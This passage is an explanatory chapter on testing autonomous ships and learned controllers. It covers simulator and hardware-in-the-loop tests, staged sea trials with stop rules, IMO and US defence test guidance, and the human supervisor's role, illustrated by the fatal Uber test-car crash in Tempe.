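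The engineers measure timing and responses to faults as well as steering. They can pull out a cable, freeze a sensor's reading or cut the power to one computer, then check whether the ship enters its fallback state. They may find that two devices use different units, or that a backup computer never starts. Tests of the software alone could miss these problems because they run on a developer's machine with ideal connections.

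Computer delays can use up much of the invented ship's 200-metre passing margin. If the computer falls ten seconds behind when many vessels are in view, the ship loses 77 metres of that margin at a closing speed of 7.7 metres per second.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests have two main drawbacks. Real equipment cannot run faster than real time, so the team gets far fewer runs. And if the simulator feeds images straight into the computer, the test bypasses the lens and cannot show how dried salt on the glass affects detection.

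Tests of a system that only advises an officer need a person to receive the advice. ASDNews' *OSI Launches Simulator and At Sea Trials of ECPINS CADA* (2025) gives a company's account of testing a collision-avoidance aid for a week in a Royal Canadian Navy bridge simulator and then for a week at sea.

### The MASS SEAS trials

In Britain, simulator results can count towards a vessel's certificate. The Naval Authority, which certifies the Ministry of Defence's ships, lets an outside organisation test whether an uncrewed vessel follows the COLREGs. The engineering consultancy BMT does this through a service called the Marine Autonomous Surface Ship Synthetic Environment Assurance System (MASS SEAS).

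According to BMT's own presentation, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Howe and Alexander, 2023), testers fit the assessment to the vessel and its task, run it in the simulator, and analyse where the system did well or badly. Their report helps the authority define a safe operating envelope, which becomes the basis for the certificate. The developer can then improve the system and repeat the process to get a wider envelope. BMT (2023) adds that there is no point in testing a vessel in crowded inshore waters if it will operate offshore.

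BMT applied the service to ARCIMS, an uncrewed mine warfare vessel that Atlas Elektronik UK developed and the Ministry of Defence owns. BMT tested the vessel's navigation system in its REMBRANDT simulator, using a syllabus of pre-approved scenarios. Some were difficult cases under the COLREGs, chosen to expose faults in the software. According to BMT, experienced master mariners, who are qualified to command ships, assessed every scenario.

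BMT, which ran the tests, reports in *New collaboration advances autonomous maritime navigation* (2025) that they defined safe operating envelopes and identified parts of the algorithm that needed work. Ian Renton, the developer's principal software engineer, agrees that the tests revealed areas for improvement, but says he also heard several times that the vessel was making safe and occasionally clever decisions while keeping a safe distance from others. Stephen Perry of the Naval Authority says the third-party report enables the authority to define an envelope and certify a vessel.

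These accounts do not give the number of scenarios or the pass rate, and they do not describe any failures. The tests found weaknesses, which is encouraging because a test that everything passes would be of little use. But an outsider cannot tell whether ARCIMS turned slightly late in one unusual encounter or misread a common one. BMT sells the testing service, though it did not build the vessel. A report in the UK Defence Journal largely repeats the participants' statements.

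*The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy* (Bain, 2025) describes three routes to certification for full autonomy. A vessel can operate in a range cleared of other traffic, normally to three nautical miles, with a person able to take control. It can work near other vessels if it is shown to detect objects at an adequate range. Or it can rely on a simulator report like BMT's, which may restrict where or in what situations it operates but allows the most freedom. The vessels with the most freedom therefore depend most on the simulator being accurate.

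Oliver, an engineer at the Ministry of Defence, argues in *Charting the Course* that MASS SEAS could fall short because REMBRANDT was primarily a simulator for training people, and so runs in real time. He expects the few scenarios this allows to give limited confidence in unusual cases. If each of the 1,024 combinations above took 20 minutes, running them all would take about 341 hours, or two weeks without a break. A simulator running 100 times faster would finish in under three and a half hours, but no master mariner could then watch every run.

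### Validating the simulator

Oliver calls a computer model useless unless someone has validated it, meaning checked that it is accurate enough for its intended use. The ship's own motion is the easiest part to validate. The team measures how the real ship turns and stops at sea, then repeats the same manoeuvres in the simulator. If the real and simulated results differ by more than the uncertainty in both can explain, Oliver considers the model essentially useless.

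A simulator can agree with measurements and still be too imprecise to use. Suppose it predicts that the invented ship will take 120 seconds to turn, give or take 60. Almost any measurement will fall within that range, but the range is too wide to help set a limit. If the real turn takes 140 seconds, the extra 20 seconds use up 154 metres of the 200-metre margin. The team should decide how much error it can accept before comparing the prediction with the measurement.

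Whole encounters are harder to validate because engineers are very unlikely to get the same vessels in the same places in similar weather at sea, whereas they can repeat a wind tunnel experiment almost exactly. Oliver recommends recording positions, speeds, wind, waves and sensor data during real trials, including from the other vessels where possible. The team can then recreate the encounter in the simulator and compare the results. Oliver says there is still no trusted way to quantify a simulation model's uncertainty, so assessors have to judge the evidence for each part of the model.

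A certificate for the simulator helps only in part. DNV sorts bridge simulators into classes, and Oliver thinks only the two most capable, A and B, are likely to be good enough for testing autonomy fully. BMT says REMBRANDT is certified in both. But DNV presents its standard as a way to support training, and a simulator realistic enough to train an officer may not be realistic enough to test a camera. A trainee can recognise a kayak in a fairly crude picture, while a learned component may react to textures or noise that a person would never notice.

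### Where simulation misleads, and why testers still need it

Some tests avoid the need for realistic images by giving the software the exact positions of all vessels. Oliver warns that testing the decision-making part in isolation is dangerous, because its inputs may not match the real world. The builder can reduce this problem by adding the missed detections and delays measured in earlier tests to the inputs. The missed detections should come in clusters, as they do in fog.

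Other traffic is also hard to simulate. A simulated vessel on a fixed route does not react when the ship turns, while a real skipper may panic, change course or assume that the ship will give way. Vasanthan and colleagues note that autonomous ships could cause confusion by responding differently from human navigators. A simulator cannot reveal this problem if it never models confused skippers. Programs that attack the ship, on the other hand, may behave worse than any real skipper would.

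Results can also become misleading when developers tune the system to the tests. If they fix every failure in a set of 50 scenarios and rerun them, a perfect score may only mean that the software now handles those 50. BMT's cycle of testing and improvement carries this risk unless the scenarios change between rounds. The old scenarios are still useful for checking that an update has not broken anything, but the decision to widen an envelope should rest on scenarios the developers have not seen.

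Even so, testers have no practical substitute for simulation when a situation is rare or dangerous. The invented ship meets a kayak on a collision course about once every 200 hours, so collecting 100 such encounters at sea would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous sailing. No responsible team would send a real kayaker in front of the ship in fog. In a simulator, the team can run that encounter as often as it likes, move the kayak ten metres to the left, and run it again after every change to the software.

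Failures in the simulator are more informative than passes. If a simulated ship hits a kayak, engineers can examine the run to find out whether the software or the simulator caused the collision. If the ship avoids the kayak a thousand times, they still have to show that the simulated kayak, waves and camera were close enough to the real ones. That requires measurements on the water, which is one reason simulation should not replace full-scale tests.

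## Staged trials

Full-scale tests expose people and property to a system not yet proved safe. Testers limit this danger with a staged trial, a series of tests in which exposure to real risk increases only after the team meets set conditions.

### The parts of a stage

Before each stage starts, the team must meet its entry conditions, which usually include good results from earlier tests, trained people, a working way to stop the system, and permission from the authorities. The plan also limits exposure by specifying where, in what weather, at what speed and for how many hours the system may run, and who may be nearby.

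The team then decides what data to collect. It has to record uneventful runs as well as failures so that it can calculate how often something goes wrong.

Stop rules specify which events suspend or end a stage. Some events are dangerous, such as passing too close to a boat. Others do no harm but show that the team has misunderstood the system, such as a sensor that fails without an alert. The team should write these rules before the trial and decide who may restart it and on what evidence, because people can find a reason to dismiss almost any single incident once an expensive ship is waiting at the quay.

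Exit conditions define the evidence needed to move to the next stage. A set number of test hours is a poor condition by itself, because a system tested for a month on an empty sea has little chance to fail.

### Three stages for the invented ship

The builder of the invented cargo ship plans the stages below. A miss is an approach in which the system does not confirm the kayak before it comes within one nautical mile of the ship.

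| | Stage 1: shadow mode | Stage 2: closed water | Stage 3: the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | The system has passed its tests on recorded data, in simulation and on the ship's own computer | Stage 1 is complete, the emergency stop works and the flag state has given permission | Stage 2 is complete and the flag state has approved the route and dates |
| Permitted exposure | Ordinary daylight voyages with the crew steering | The system steers towards dummy kayaks, first at 4 knots and then at 10, while guard boats keep others away | The system steers in daylight for 360 hours over three months, with an officer ready to take over |
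| Data collected | Sensor recordings, the commands the system would have given, the crew's actions and a lookout's log of small craft | The same, plus the distance at which the system confirms each dummy and starts to turn | The same, plus every takeover, alert and close pass |
| Stop rules | Suspend if a sensor fails without an alert | End a run if the ship has not started to turn at 1,200 metres, and suspend the stage at the third miss | Suspend after any miss, and end the stage if another vessel has to make an emergency turn |
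| Exit conditions | 200 hours, with every disagreement between system and crew explained | 100 approaches with no more than two misses, and a correct fallback in every planned fault test | 360 hours, with every takeover explained |

In stage 1 the system runs in shadow mode, receiving live data but controlling nothing, so other people on the water face no more danger than on an ordinary voyage. The team should get a good count of false alarms, since the system can raise one at any time, but will learn much less about misses. The ship meets a kayak on a collision course about once every 200 hours, so the team can expect one such meeting during this stage and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

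The lookout keeps a separate log because a kayak that the system missed would not appear in the system's own records. Even with a perfect log, shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the system's decisions had been carried out. If the officer turns early to avoid a yacht, the encounter ends before the system would have acted. The team can replay the encounter in the simulator with the system in control, but the result depends on how the simulated yacht behaves.

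Stage 2 uses dummies so that nobody has to sit in the ship's path. Each dummy kayak carries a heated mannequin, since a cold one would look different from a living person on the thermal camera. The officer knows where the dummy is and can take over in 10 seconds, rather than the 60 that the builder allows in service. The turn takes another 120 seconds. At the closing speed of 7.7 metres per second, the ship and the dummy cover about 1,000 metres in those 130 seconds, and the passing margin adds 200 metres. The officer therefore takes over at 1,200 metres. A shorter distance would be enough on the slower runs, but a single number is easier to remember.

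Stopping the trial at the third miss is a compromise between halting an acceptable system and letting a worse one continue. If the system's true miss rate is one approach in 100, as the pass mark allows, there is about an 8 percent chance that it will miss three or more in 100 approaches and the trial will stop needlessly. If the true rate is five in 100, the rule will stop the trial 88 percent of the time. Stopping at the second miss would raise that to 96 percent, but would also stop about a quarter of trials of the acceptable system. These figures assume that the misses are independent, so the team should spread the approaches over different days, light conditions and kayak colours. A trial of 100 approaches can justify moving to the next stage but is too small to prove that the system meets the pass mark.

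In stage 3, the limit on hours protects people in case the earlier results were misleading. The ship should meet about 1.8 kayaks on a collision course in 360 hours. If the system misses one in 100 and the officer catches nine out of ten misses, the chance that both fail on the same kayak during the stage is about 1 in 560. If the system is ten times worse than the team believes, the chance is about 1 in 56. A cautious team might halve the hours or sail in a season with fewer kayaks. The stop rule also helps, because a single miss that the officer catches suspends the trial before the ship meets many more kayaks.

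### Permission for trials at sea

IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019) apply to trials like this one. They define a trial as one or more experiments, run over a limited period, to evaluate another way of performing a function or satisfying an existing rule. The flag state decides whether the ship may take part. The organisers may also need permission from the country whose coast or port they will use.

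Each trial needs its own scope and objective. The organisers should reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, prepare for emergencies and keep evaluating safety throughout the trial. If the trial exceeds its safety parameters, they should suspend or stop it. The guidelines contain no numbers for these parameters, so the builder of the invented ship would have to propose the 1,200-metre rule and defend it to the flag state. That flexibility is sensible in guidance that covers every kind of vessel and system, but two flag states could accept very different stop rules for similar ships.

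IMO also expects a trial to be at least as safe as its existing rules would make it. A trial of an unproven system can meet this requirement because the safety does not have to come from the system. In stage 2 it comes mostly from the guard boats, the dummies and the officer, so the trial can be safe even if the system turns out to be bad.

Before the trial, the organisers should take reasonable steps to tell anyone it might affect, and they should report the details to the authorities early enough for the news to spread. Merchant ships routinely receive navigational warnings, but a family renting kayaks on a beach probably won't see one. The builder could put up notices at slipways and rental shops, but should not count them as protection when calculating the risk.

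Under the guidelines, everyone running the trial should also have information about the basis of the automated system's judgements. Ordinary steering software can display the vessels it is tracking and the course it plans. The learned component can mark a suspected kayak on the screen and give a confidence score, but the officer can't see from these why it reported a kayak.

### The MASS Code's approval process

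The MASS Code goes beyond the trial guidelines, which cover only the trial itself, to cover the whole process of obtaining a certificate. The IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, with effect from 1 July (IMO, 2026). It applies to cargo ships but not warships, and is voluntary so that countries can try it before it becomes binding.

The five approval steps listed earlier require the following work:

1. In preliminary design, the applicant submits the concept of operations, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment. It also drafts an approval basis, which sets out the requirements the ship will have to meet.
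2. For preliminary approval, the applicant adds a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, and a list of any departures from existing rules. The flag state also has to approve the plan for verification and validation.
3. During testing and simulation, the applicant submits each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards. The report has to link the results to the plan and the design documents.
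4. For final approval, the applicant shows that the tests have met the requirements in the approval basis. Surveyors then inspect the ship.
5. In operation, the ship keeps to the conditions set during approval, and significant changes can require new surveys.

In step 3, the ship has to operate to complete its tests, but it does not yet have the certificate that would let it operate. IMO deals with this through provisional certificates. The flag state may issue one before full-scale testing if the applicant has tested the individual systems, the authority has accepted any simulation results, and the applicant has updated the design documents to match. The flag state limits the certificate to a set period and area, based on what the applicant proposed in the test plan.

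For the invented ship, one provisional certificate would naturally cover the closed water of stage 2, and another would cover the route in stage 3. The builder could request both at once. Separate certificates would let the authority examine the misses before the ship sails among real kayaks.

Even with a provisional certificate, IMO wants tests to have layers of protection beyond the final design's safeguards, such as a different mode of operation. For instance, a builder who intends to run a ship from a control room ashore could keep a full crew on board during the trial. The test plan must also ensure that the tests create no additional hazards, such as a guard boat crossing in front of the ship to turn a yacht away.

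The Code recommends simulation or model tests before full-scale trials, but says that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". If remote operators will control a ship, they should also take part in realistic validation before the ship gets its certificates.

IMO asks ships to keep their electronic records for at least 30 days, so a team that kept them only that long would have lost the first two months of stage 3 by the end. The team should copy the records ashore during the trial. The certificate also lapses if the ship changes flag, and the new flag state has to satisfy itself that the ship complies before issuing its own.

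Shortly before adoption, delegates were still unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The adopted text makes the flag state responsible. This follows normal shipping practice, but the people most exposed to a trial may live in a different country from the officials who approve it, so the coastal state's permission under the 2019 guidelines is an important check. The committee noted a proposal to review those guidelines now that the Code exists, but left it to interested parties to submit papers.

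### Learning from the first ships

IMO intends to use experience with the voluntary Code to write a mandatory one. The committee agreed at the May session to set up an experience-building phase, in which countries and companies would report how the Code works in practice. But the committee's working group ran out of time to design the phase.

That task passed to the committee's next session, MSC 112, so the committee has not yet decided how the phase will work. The session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The committee's draft instructions for the session cover a framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data repository.

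Japan has proposed a standard feedback form with three categories, South Korea has proposed a three-stage framework like the one used for ships' ballast water, and the industry group One Sea wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Other delegates warned against overburdening those who report. IMO also recorded the view that the target date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

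The template could matter as much as any rule in the Code. Suppose one shipowner counts a takeover whenever the officer touches the controls, and another counts only emergencies. Ten takeovers on the first ship might be a better result than two on the second, and nobody could tell from the totals. Useful records would include the hours the system spent in control, the conditions, and every stop and its cause. The 2019 guidelines encourage organisers to share such information but do not set a common format.

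IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. The objecting delegations have a good case, because the framework for collecting the evidence does not exist yet, and IMO plans to develop the mandatory text in 2028.

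Some evidence will come from ships already sailing. The *Yara Birkeland*, in service under human supervision since 2022, resembles a very long version of the invented ship's stage 3. Its years of service show that a ship built for autonomy can do commercial work. They would be stronger evidence about the autonomy itself if accompanied by the number of hours the ship ran without human control and the reason for each intervention.

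Japan is testing on a larger scale. It told the committee that the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project involves trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Using several vessels could help the team distinguish faults in a shared system from problems specific to one ship. Having two centres also lets the team test whether one can take over from the other.

### Developmental and operational testing in defence

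Armed forces divide their trials partly by purpose. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the equipment against its specification while they can still change it. The system's developer, a contractor or the government may carry out the tests. Operational testing follows, with the trained operators and realistic conditions described earlier. A developmental tester may warn the crew about a planned fault and repeat it ten times, whereas an operational tester wants to know how a crew responds to an unexpected fault.

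With AI, testers need to answer some of those questions about people earlier. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that developmental testers examine how people and machines work together, whether unexpected behaviour emerges, and whether operators have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on the system as much as its performance warrants. The results can change both the system's design and the plan for using it. If operators keep ignoring a detector because of its false alarms, a better detector might help, but so might giving its reports to a different crew member.

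DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how well equipment survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The manual begins by distinguishing four sets of data.

Developers train the model on the first data set and adjust its settings with the second. DoD calls the second the validation set, although this is unrelated to validating a system in real use. Developers and testers share the third set so that both evaluate the finished model consistently. The fourth is an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other three.

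The independent set should represent real operations and include familiar conditions, unfamiliar conditions and some erroneous inputs. For the invented ship, testers might include images of paddleboards, kayaks in colours that the builder never photographed, and scenes shot through wet lenses. As with simulated scenarios, the set loses some of its value each time the testers report results, because the builder can tune the system to those results. DoD wants the set to grow over time, which would help with this problem and broaden the test.

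The manual treats tests of the model alone as optional, but testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system. A detector that works well on a powerful laboratory computer may have to run on a much smaller one in a vehicle. Engineers may compress the model to make it fit, and this can change its answers. DoD therefore asks testers to consider the effects of compression and how the model interacts with other components and users. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors, since two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

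Testers should measure how often the system does its job correctly, how often it performs tasks that nobody intended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They also have to allow for randomness in training, because training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and a good result for one may not hold for the other.

For trials that are too dangerous or expensive to stage entirely with real equipment, the manual allows a mixture of real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. The invented ship could undergo a similar trial before stage 2, sailing on empty water while engineers insert a simulated kayak into its sensor data. The team would see how the ship itself turns, including any delays, without the risk of running anybody down. Like a hardware-in-the-loop test, this would not test the lens, because the simulated data enters after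 it.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because DoD considers the test procedures for it the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but DoD says it will update the manual when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers a camera that identifies boats but not a controller that learned to steer in a simulator through reinforcement learning, even though the controller's mistakes could be just as dangerous.

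Manual 5000.101 probably still applies, though the evidence is indirect. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists its parent instruction from December 2024 and shows no replacement in later entries up to April 2026. A newer instruction from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, also relies on the parent instruction and two companion manuals, but does not list Manual 5000.101 with them. A contractor should therefore confirm the manual's status before writing it into a test plan. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, was still reporting on operational tests in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

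### From acceptance tests to closed-loop control

Process plants already test new equipment in two stages. In a factory acceptance test, the customer watches the equipment run at the supplier's factory before delivery, often with simulated signals. After installation, a site acceptance test repeats the important checks with the plant's real sensors, valves and wiring. Faults are cheaper to repair at the supplier's factory, but only the site test can reveal installation faults such as swapped cables.

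Both tests mainly check whether the equipment matches the specification in the contract. A learned controller could pass them and still run the plant badly, because a few days of testing cover few of the conditions it will operate in. For example, engineers learn little from a winter test about how the controller will perform in summer, when the cooling water is warmer. Engineers can continue the trial after acceptance by giving the controller more authority in steps, from shadow mode to advice and then to closed-loop control.

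Suppose a plant owner wants a learned controller to set the steam valve on a chemical reactor. In shadow mode, the controller calculates a valve position every minute while the operators continue to run the plant. The team compares the controller's valve positions with the operators' and investigates large differences.

These comparisons can be misleading because the controller's decisions do not affect the reactor. Suppose the operators deliberately hold the reactor two degrees below the controller's target. The controller keeps requesting more steam because the temperature stays low. If it adds one percentage point a minute to its own last request, the requested valve position will rise from half open to fully open in 50 minutes. Engineers who read the log might conclude that the controller is dangerous, when its requests rose only because they did not move the valve. They can prevent this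 by resetting the controller's calculation each minute to the valve's actual position.

The opposite mistake is more serious. A controller may look sensible in shadow mode and then make the temperature swing once it controls the valve, because each correction arrives too late and causes the next error. Shadow mode cannot reveal these problems, though a good plant simulator can reveal some of them.

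In the next step, the controller recommends a valve position and an operator decides whether to use it. The team can now see how the plant responds, but only to the recommendations that operators accept, and operators will tend to reject the strange ones. A high success rate among accepted recommendations is therefore little evidence of how the controller would do alone. Recording the rejected recommendations, with the operator's reasons, gives the team a list of cases to try in the simulator.

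In closed-loop control, the learned controller moves the valve itself. The team might start with one day shift, let the valve move only between 45 and 55 percent open, and limit its movement to one percentage point a minute. The operators can return to the old controller with a single switch. The emergency shutdown stays separate, as in the hydrogen-warning system described earlier, so the learned controller cannot disable it.

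The stop rule has to leave the operators time to act. If the temperature can rise by two degrees a minute and they need three minutes to regain control, they must take over at least six degrees below the emergency shutdown point. A ten-degree margin would allow for a slow sensor. If the temperature keeps reaching the takeover limit, the stage has failed, even though the shutdown never triggered.

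Temperature is easy to watch, but checking product quality may require a laboratory test that takes hours. A plant that makes five tonnes an hour will produce 20 tonnes before a four-hour test shows that something is wrong. The first closed-loop runs should therefore be short, and the product should go to a separate tank until the results arrive. The team can then lengthen the runs, widen the valve limits and add night shifts, preferably changing one of these at a time so that it knows what caused any new problem.

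### Do uncrewed systems permit bolder tests?

Because an uncrewed boat has nobody on board who could drown, it can go into rougher seas, run closer to obstacles and continue after a failure that would force a crewed boat to turn back. Supporters of bolder tests argue that engineers learn a system's limits by exceeding them, and that overly cautious trials leave customers to discover those limits. Ending a trial at the first sign of trouble also prevents engineers from finding out whether the system would have recovered.

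This argument is strong where the risk is to people on board. Removing them does not reduce the danger to a kayaker, a guard boat or the crew that has to recover a damaged vessel, and may increase it, because nobody on board can keep watch and intervene. The IMO's MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Under its trial guidelines, trials should provide the same degree of safety as existing rules. Neither document gives an organiser a reason to accept more risk to outsiders because the vessel is empty.

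A cleared area allows bold tests only if the vessel stays inside it. The British naval route described earlier normally clears traffic out to three nautical miles, a distance that a boat leaving the centre at 20 knots covers in nine minutes. The team therefore needs an emergency stop that works when the radio link has failed, like the one on the Royal Navy's boat, and has to test it at full speed. If the stop failed too, carrying only enough fuel for the day's runs would limit how far the boat could go.

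The builder of the invented ship can use the same freedom on a smaller scale. It could mount the ship's cameras and computer on a small uncrewed boat in the cleared area, send the boat towards dummy kayaks and let it hit some of them. The team would learn whether the system detects a kayak late or never detects it. Stage 2 runs cannot show this because they end at 1,200 metres. The small boat turns much faster than the ship and its cameras sit lower, so the results would help explain the misses but would not count towards the 100 approaches. The ship itself would keep its officer and its stop rule.

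## People who supervise a trial

Most staged trials rely on a supervisor, who watches the system and takes over when needed. This protects other people from faults that earlier tests missed. In the hypothetical cargo ship example, the supervisor is the officer on the bridge. Outside observers may also attend to judge the trial, but they do not take over.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs to see what the system is doing as well as what is happening around it. On a ship, for example, the officer has to know which vessels the system has detected and how it will respond to them. If the officer can see a kayak from the bridge but the display doesn't show it, that may be the only sign of a fault.

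The supervisor also needs authority to take over without asking anyone. If managers complain about every unnecessary takeover, officers will start waiting until they are sure, which leaves them less time to act. The controls also have to work. The IMO wants the override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, because a frozen navigation computer might not process a command to switch off.

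Attending a course is weak evidence that someone can supervise a trial. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators demonstrate their competence in simulators that include degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels to supervise and emergency handovers.

### The time available

A supervisor must have time to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. Acting includes completing the manoeuvre, which on a ship can take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

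Suppose a motorboat and the invented ship approach each other at 10 knots each, so they close at 20. If the motorboat comes into view at one nautical mile, they will meet in 180 seconds. A hard emergency turn takes 90 seconds, compared with 120 for the ordinary turn, so the officer has 90 seconds to notice, understand and give the order. Keeping the 200-metre passing margin takes another 19 seconds and leaves 71. The builder assumes that an officer may need 60 seconds, so the plan works with 11 seconds to spare. The ordinary turn would leave the officer only 41 seconds, which is not enough.

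Supervising also makes it harder to notice a problem in time. An officer steering by hand can turn as soon as the motorboat appears, but a supervisor has to wait to see whether the system will turn. If the system normally starts its turn 40 seconds after detecting a vessel, the officer cannot recognise a failure until then, by which time only 31 of the 71 seconds remain. A display that shows the planned turn immediately would remove most of this wait.

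Understanding a situation also takes time. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* uses a standard definition of situational awareness, which is perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A person who was doing something else has to do all three before choosing a safe action.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving the modified Volvo, with one supervisor in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline.

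| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
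| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the supervisor steers | Begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had trained its supervisors to expect such pedestrians, so it knew about a hazard that its software could not handle.

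Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash entirely. The software did not warn the supervisor when the delay began.

The supervisor was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver might first have seen Herzberg as the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car needed about two seconds to stop, which left the supervisor about 1.9 seconds to notice her, understand the danger and start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. But a plan that gives a supervisor less than two seconds to react requires almost unbroken attention.

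Uber had also removed two protections. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two-person crews.

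Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its supervisors. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

### Evidence on attention and takeover times

The NTSB's review of research found that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. The Tempe supervisor had completed the same route 73 times with the automation in control.

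Experiments on attention give a more mixed picture. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which gamers and trained navigators supervised simulated ships. Participants watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one or three vessels, and had 20 or 60 seconds to respond to a critical situation. Some had software to support their decisions. The length of the watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. People did worse with three vessels, with less time or without the software, and neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

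*Mind the road*, a driving-simulator study that recorded brain activity, found no overall change over time in how quickly people responded to hazards. Responses slowed slightly under partial automation but stayed fairly stable in manual driving. These results are reassuring about short sessions, but half an hour in a simulator is a poor guide to how quickly people will respond in the third month of a sea trial.

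Takeovers on real ships may take much longer than the simulated ones. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a survey by Wróbel and colleagues about conventional merchant ships, in which responding and regaining awareness could take minutes, including the walk to the controls. The officer in the invented example has 71 seconds, so the trial plan has to keep the officer at the controls.

Many takeover experiments start with an alarm. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, for example, drivers travelling at 60 to 100 km/h received a takeover request four or five seconds before a predicted collision. A trial supervisor may get no such request, because a system that has failed to detect a hazard, such as a kayak, has nothing to trigger an alarm. Reaction times measured from an alarm therefore leave out much of the time a supervisor needs to notice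 the problem.

The participants may also differ from working supervisors. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used 18 postgraduate students and research staff aged 24 to 35 to study how people monitor hazards around simulated ground vehicles and drones. A ship's officer may be older, more experienced and poorly rested.

The builder should therefore measure how quickly its own officers respond. Stage 2 of the invented trial cannot measure this, because the officer knows where each dummy kayak is. The team could put officers in a bridge simulator and make the system fail without warning two hours into a quiet watch. It should plan for the slow responses rather than the average. If responses average 40 seconds but one in ten takes more than 80, officers will miss the 71-second limit at least one time in ten.

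In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) draw on 22 demonstrator projects to argue that safety assurance must cover the interactions between a system and the people and services around it. By that standard, the test results should include the officer's response times as well as the camera's miss rate.

### How takeovers distort the results

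A takeover protects people but also ends the test at its most informative moment. If the officer turns the ship just before the system would have failed, the ship passes safely and the log may not reveal the failure. But if the system was about to turn safely on its own, the officer's intervention looks like a system failure in the log. The number of takeovers therefore depends on the officer's caution as well as the system's quality.

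The invented ship's pass mark avoids part of this problem because the team scores the first detection at one nautical mile, usually before the officer needs to act. It does not protect the steering results. The ship is expected to meet only about two kayaks on a collision course in stage 3, and if the officer takes over both times, the team will not see the system complete a turn away from a real kayak.

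Recording why each takeover happened helps engineers decide which ones to examine first. Uber's tablet gave supervisors ten seconds to label a takeover either "Critical", for a potentially hazardous situation, or "Autonomy", for a harmless one that usually involved odd behaviour by the system. These labels record the supervisor's opinion, not what the system would have done without the takeover.

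### Replaying interventions

Testers can replay a takeover in a simulator, as they can with encounters from shadow mode, to estimate what would have happened without it.

1. Engineers load the recorded positions, speeds and sensor data, and check that the simulated ship follows the real ship's path up to the takeover.
2. They remove the officer's commands and let the same version of the software continue.
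3. They repeat the run with different movements by the other vessel, because its recorded movements after the takeover were partly a response to the officer's turn.
4. They count the runs in which the ship would have come too close.

After the Tempe crash, companies used similar methods to replay it with different safeguards. Volvo simulated its own warning and braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in its product doing well. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a closed course with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly, which makes Volvo's result more believable.

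Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is weaker evidence that the software had improved in general, because Uber's engineers already knew which crash it had to avoid.

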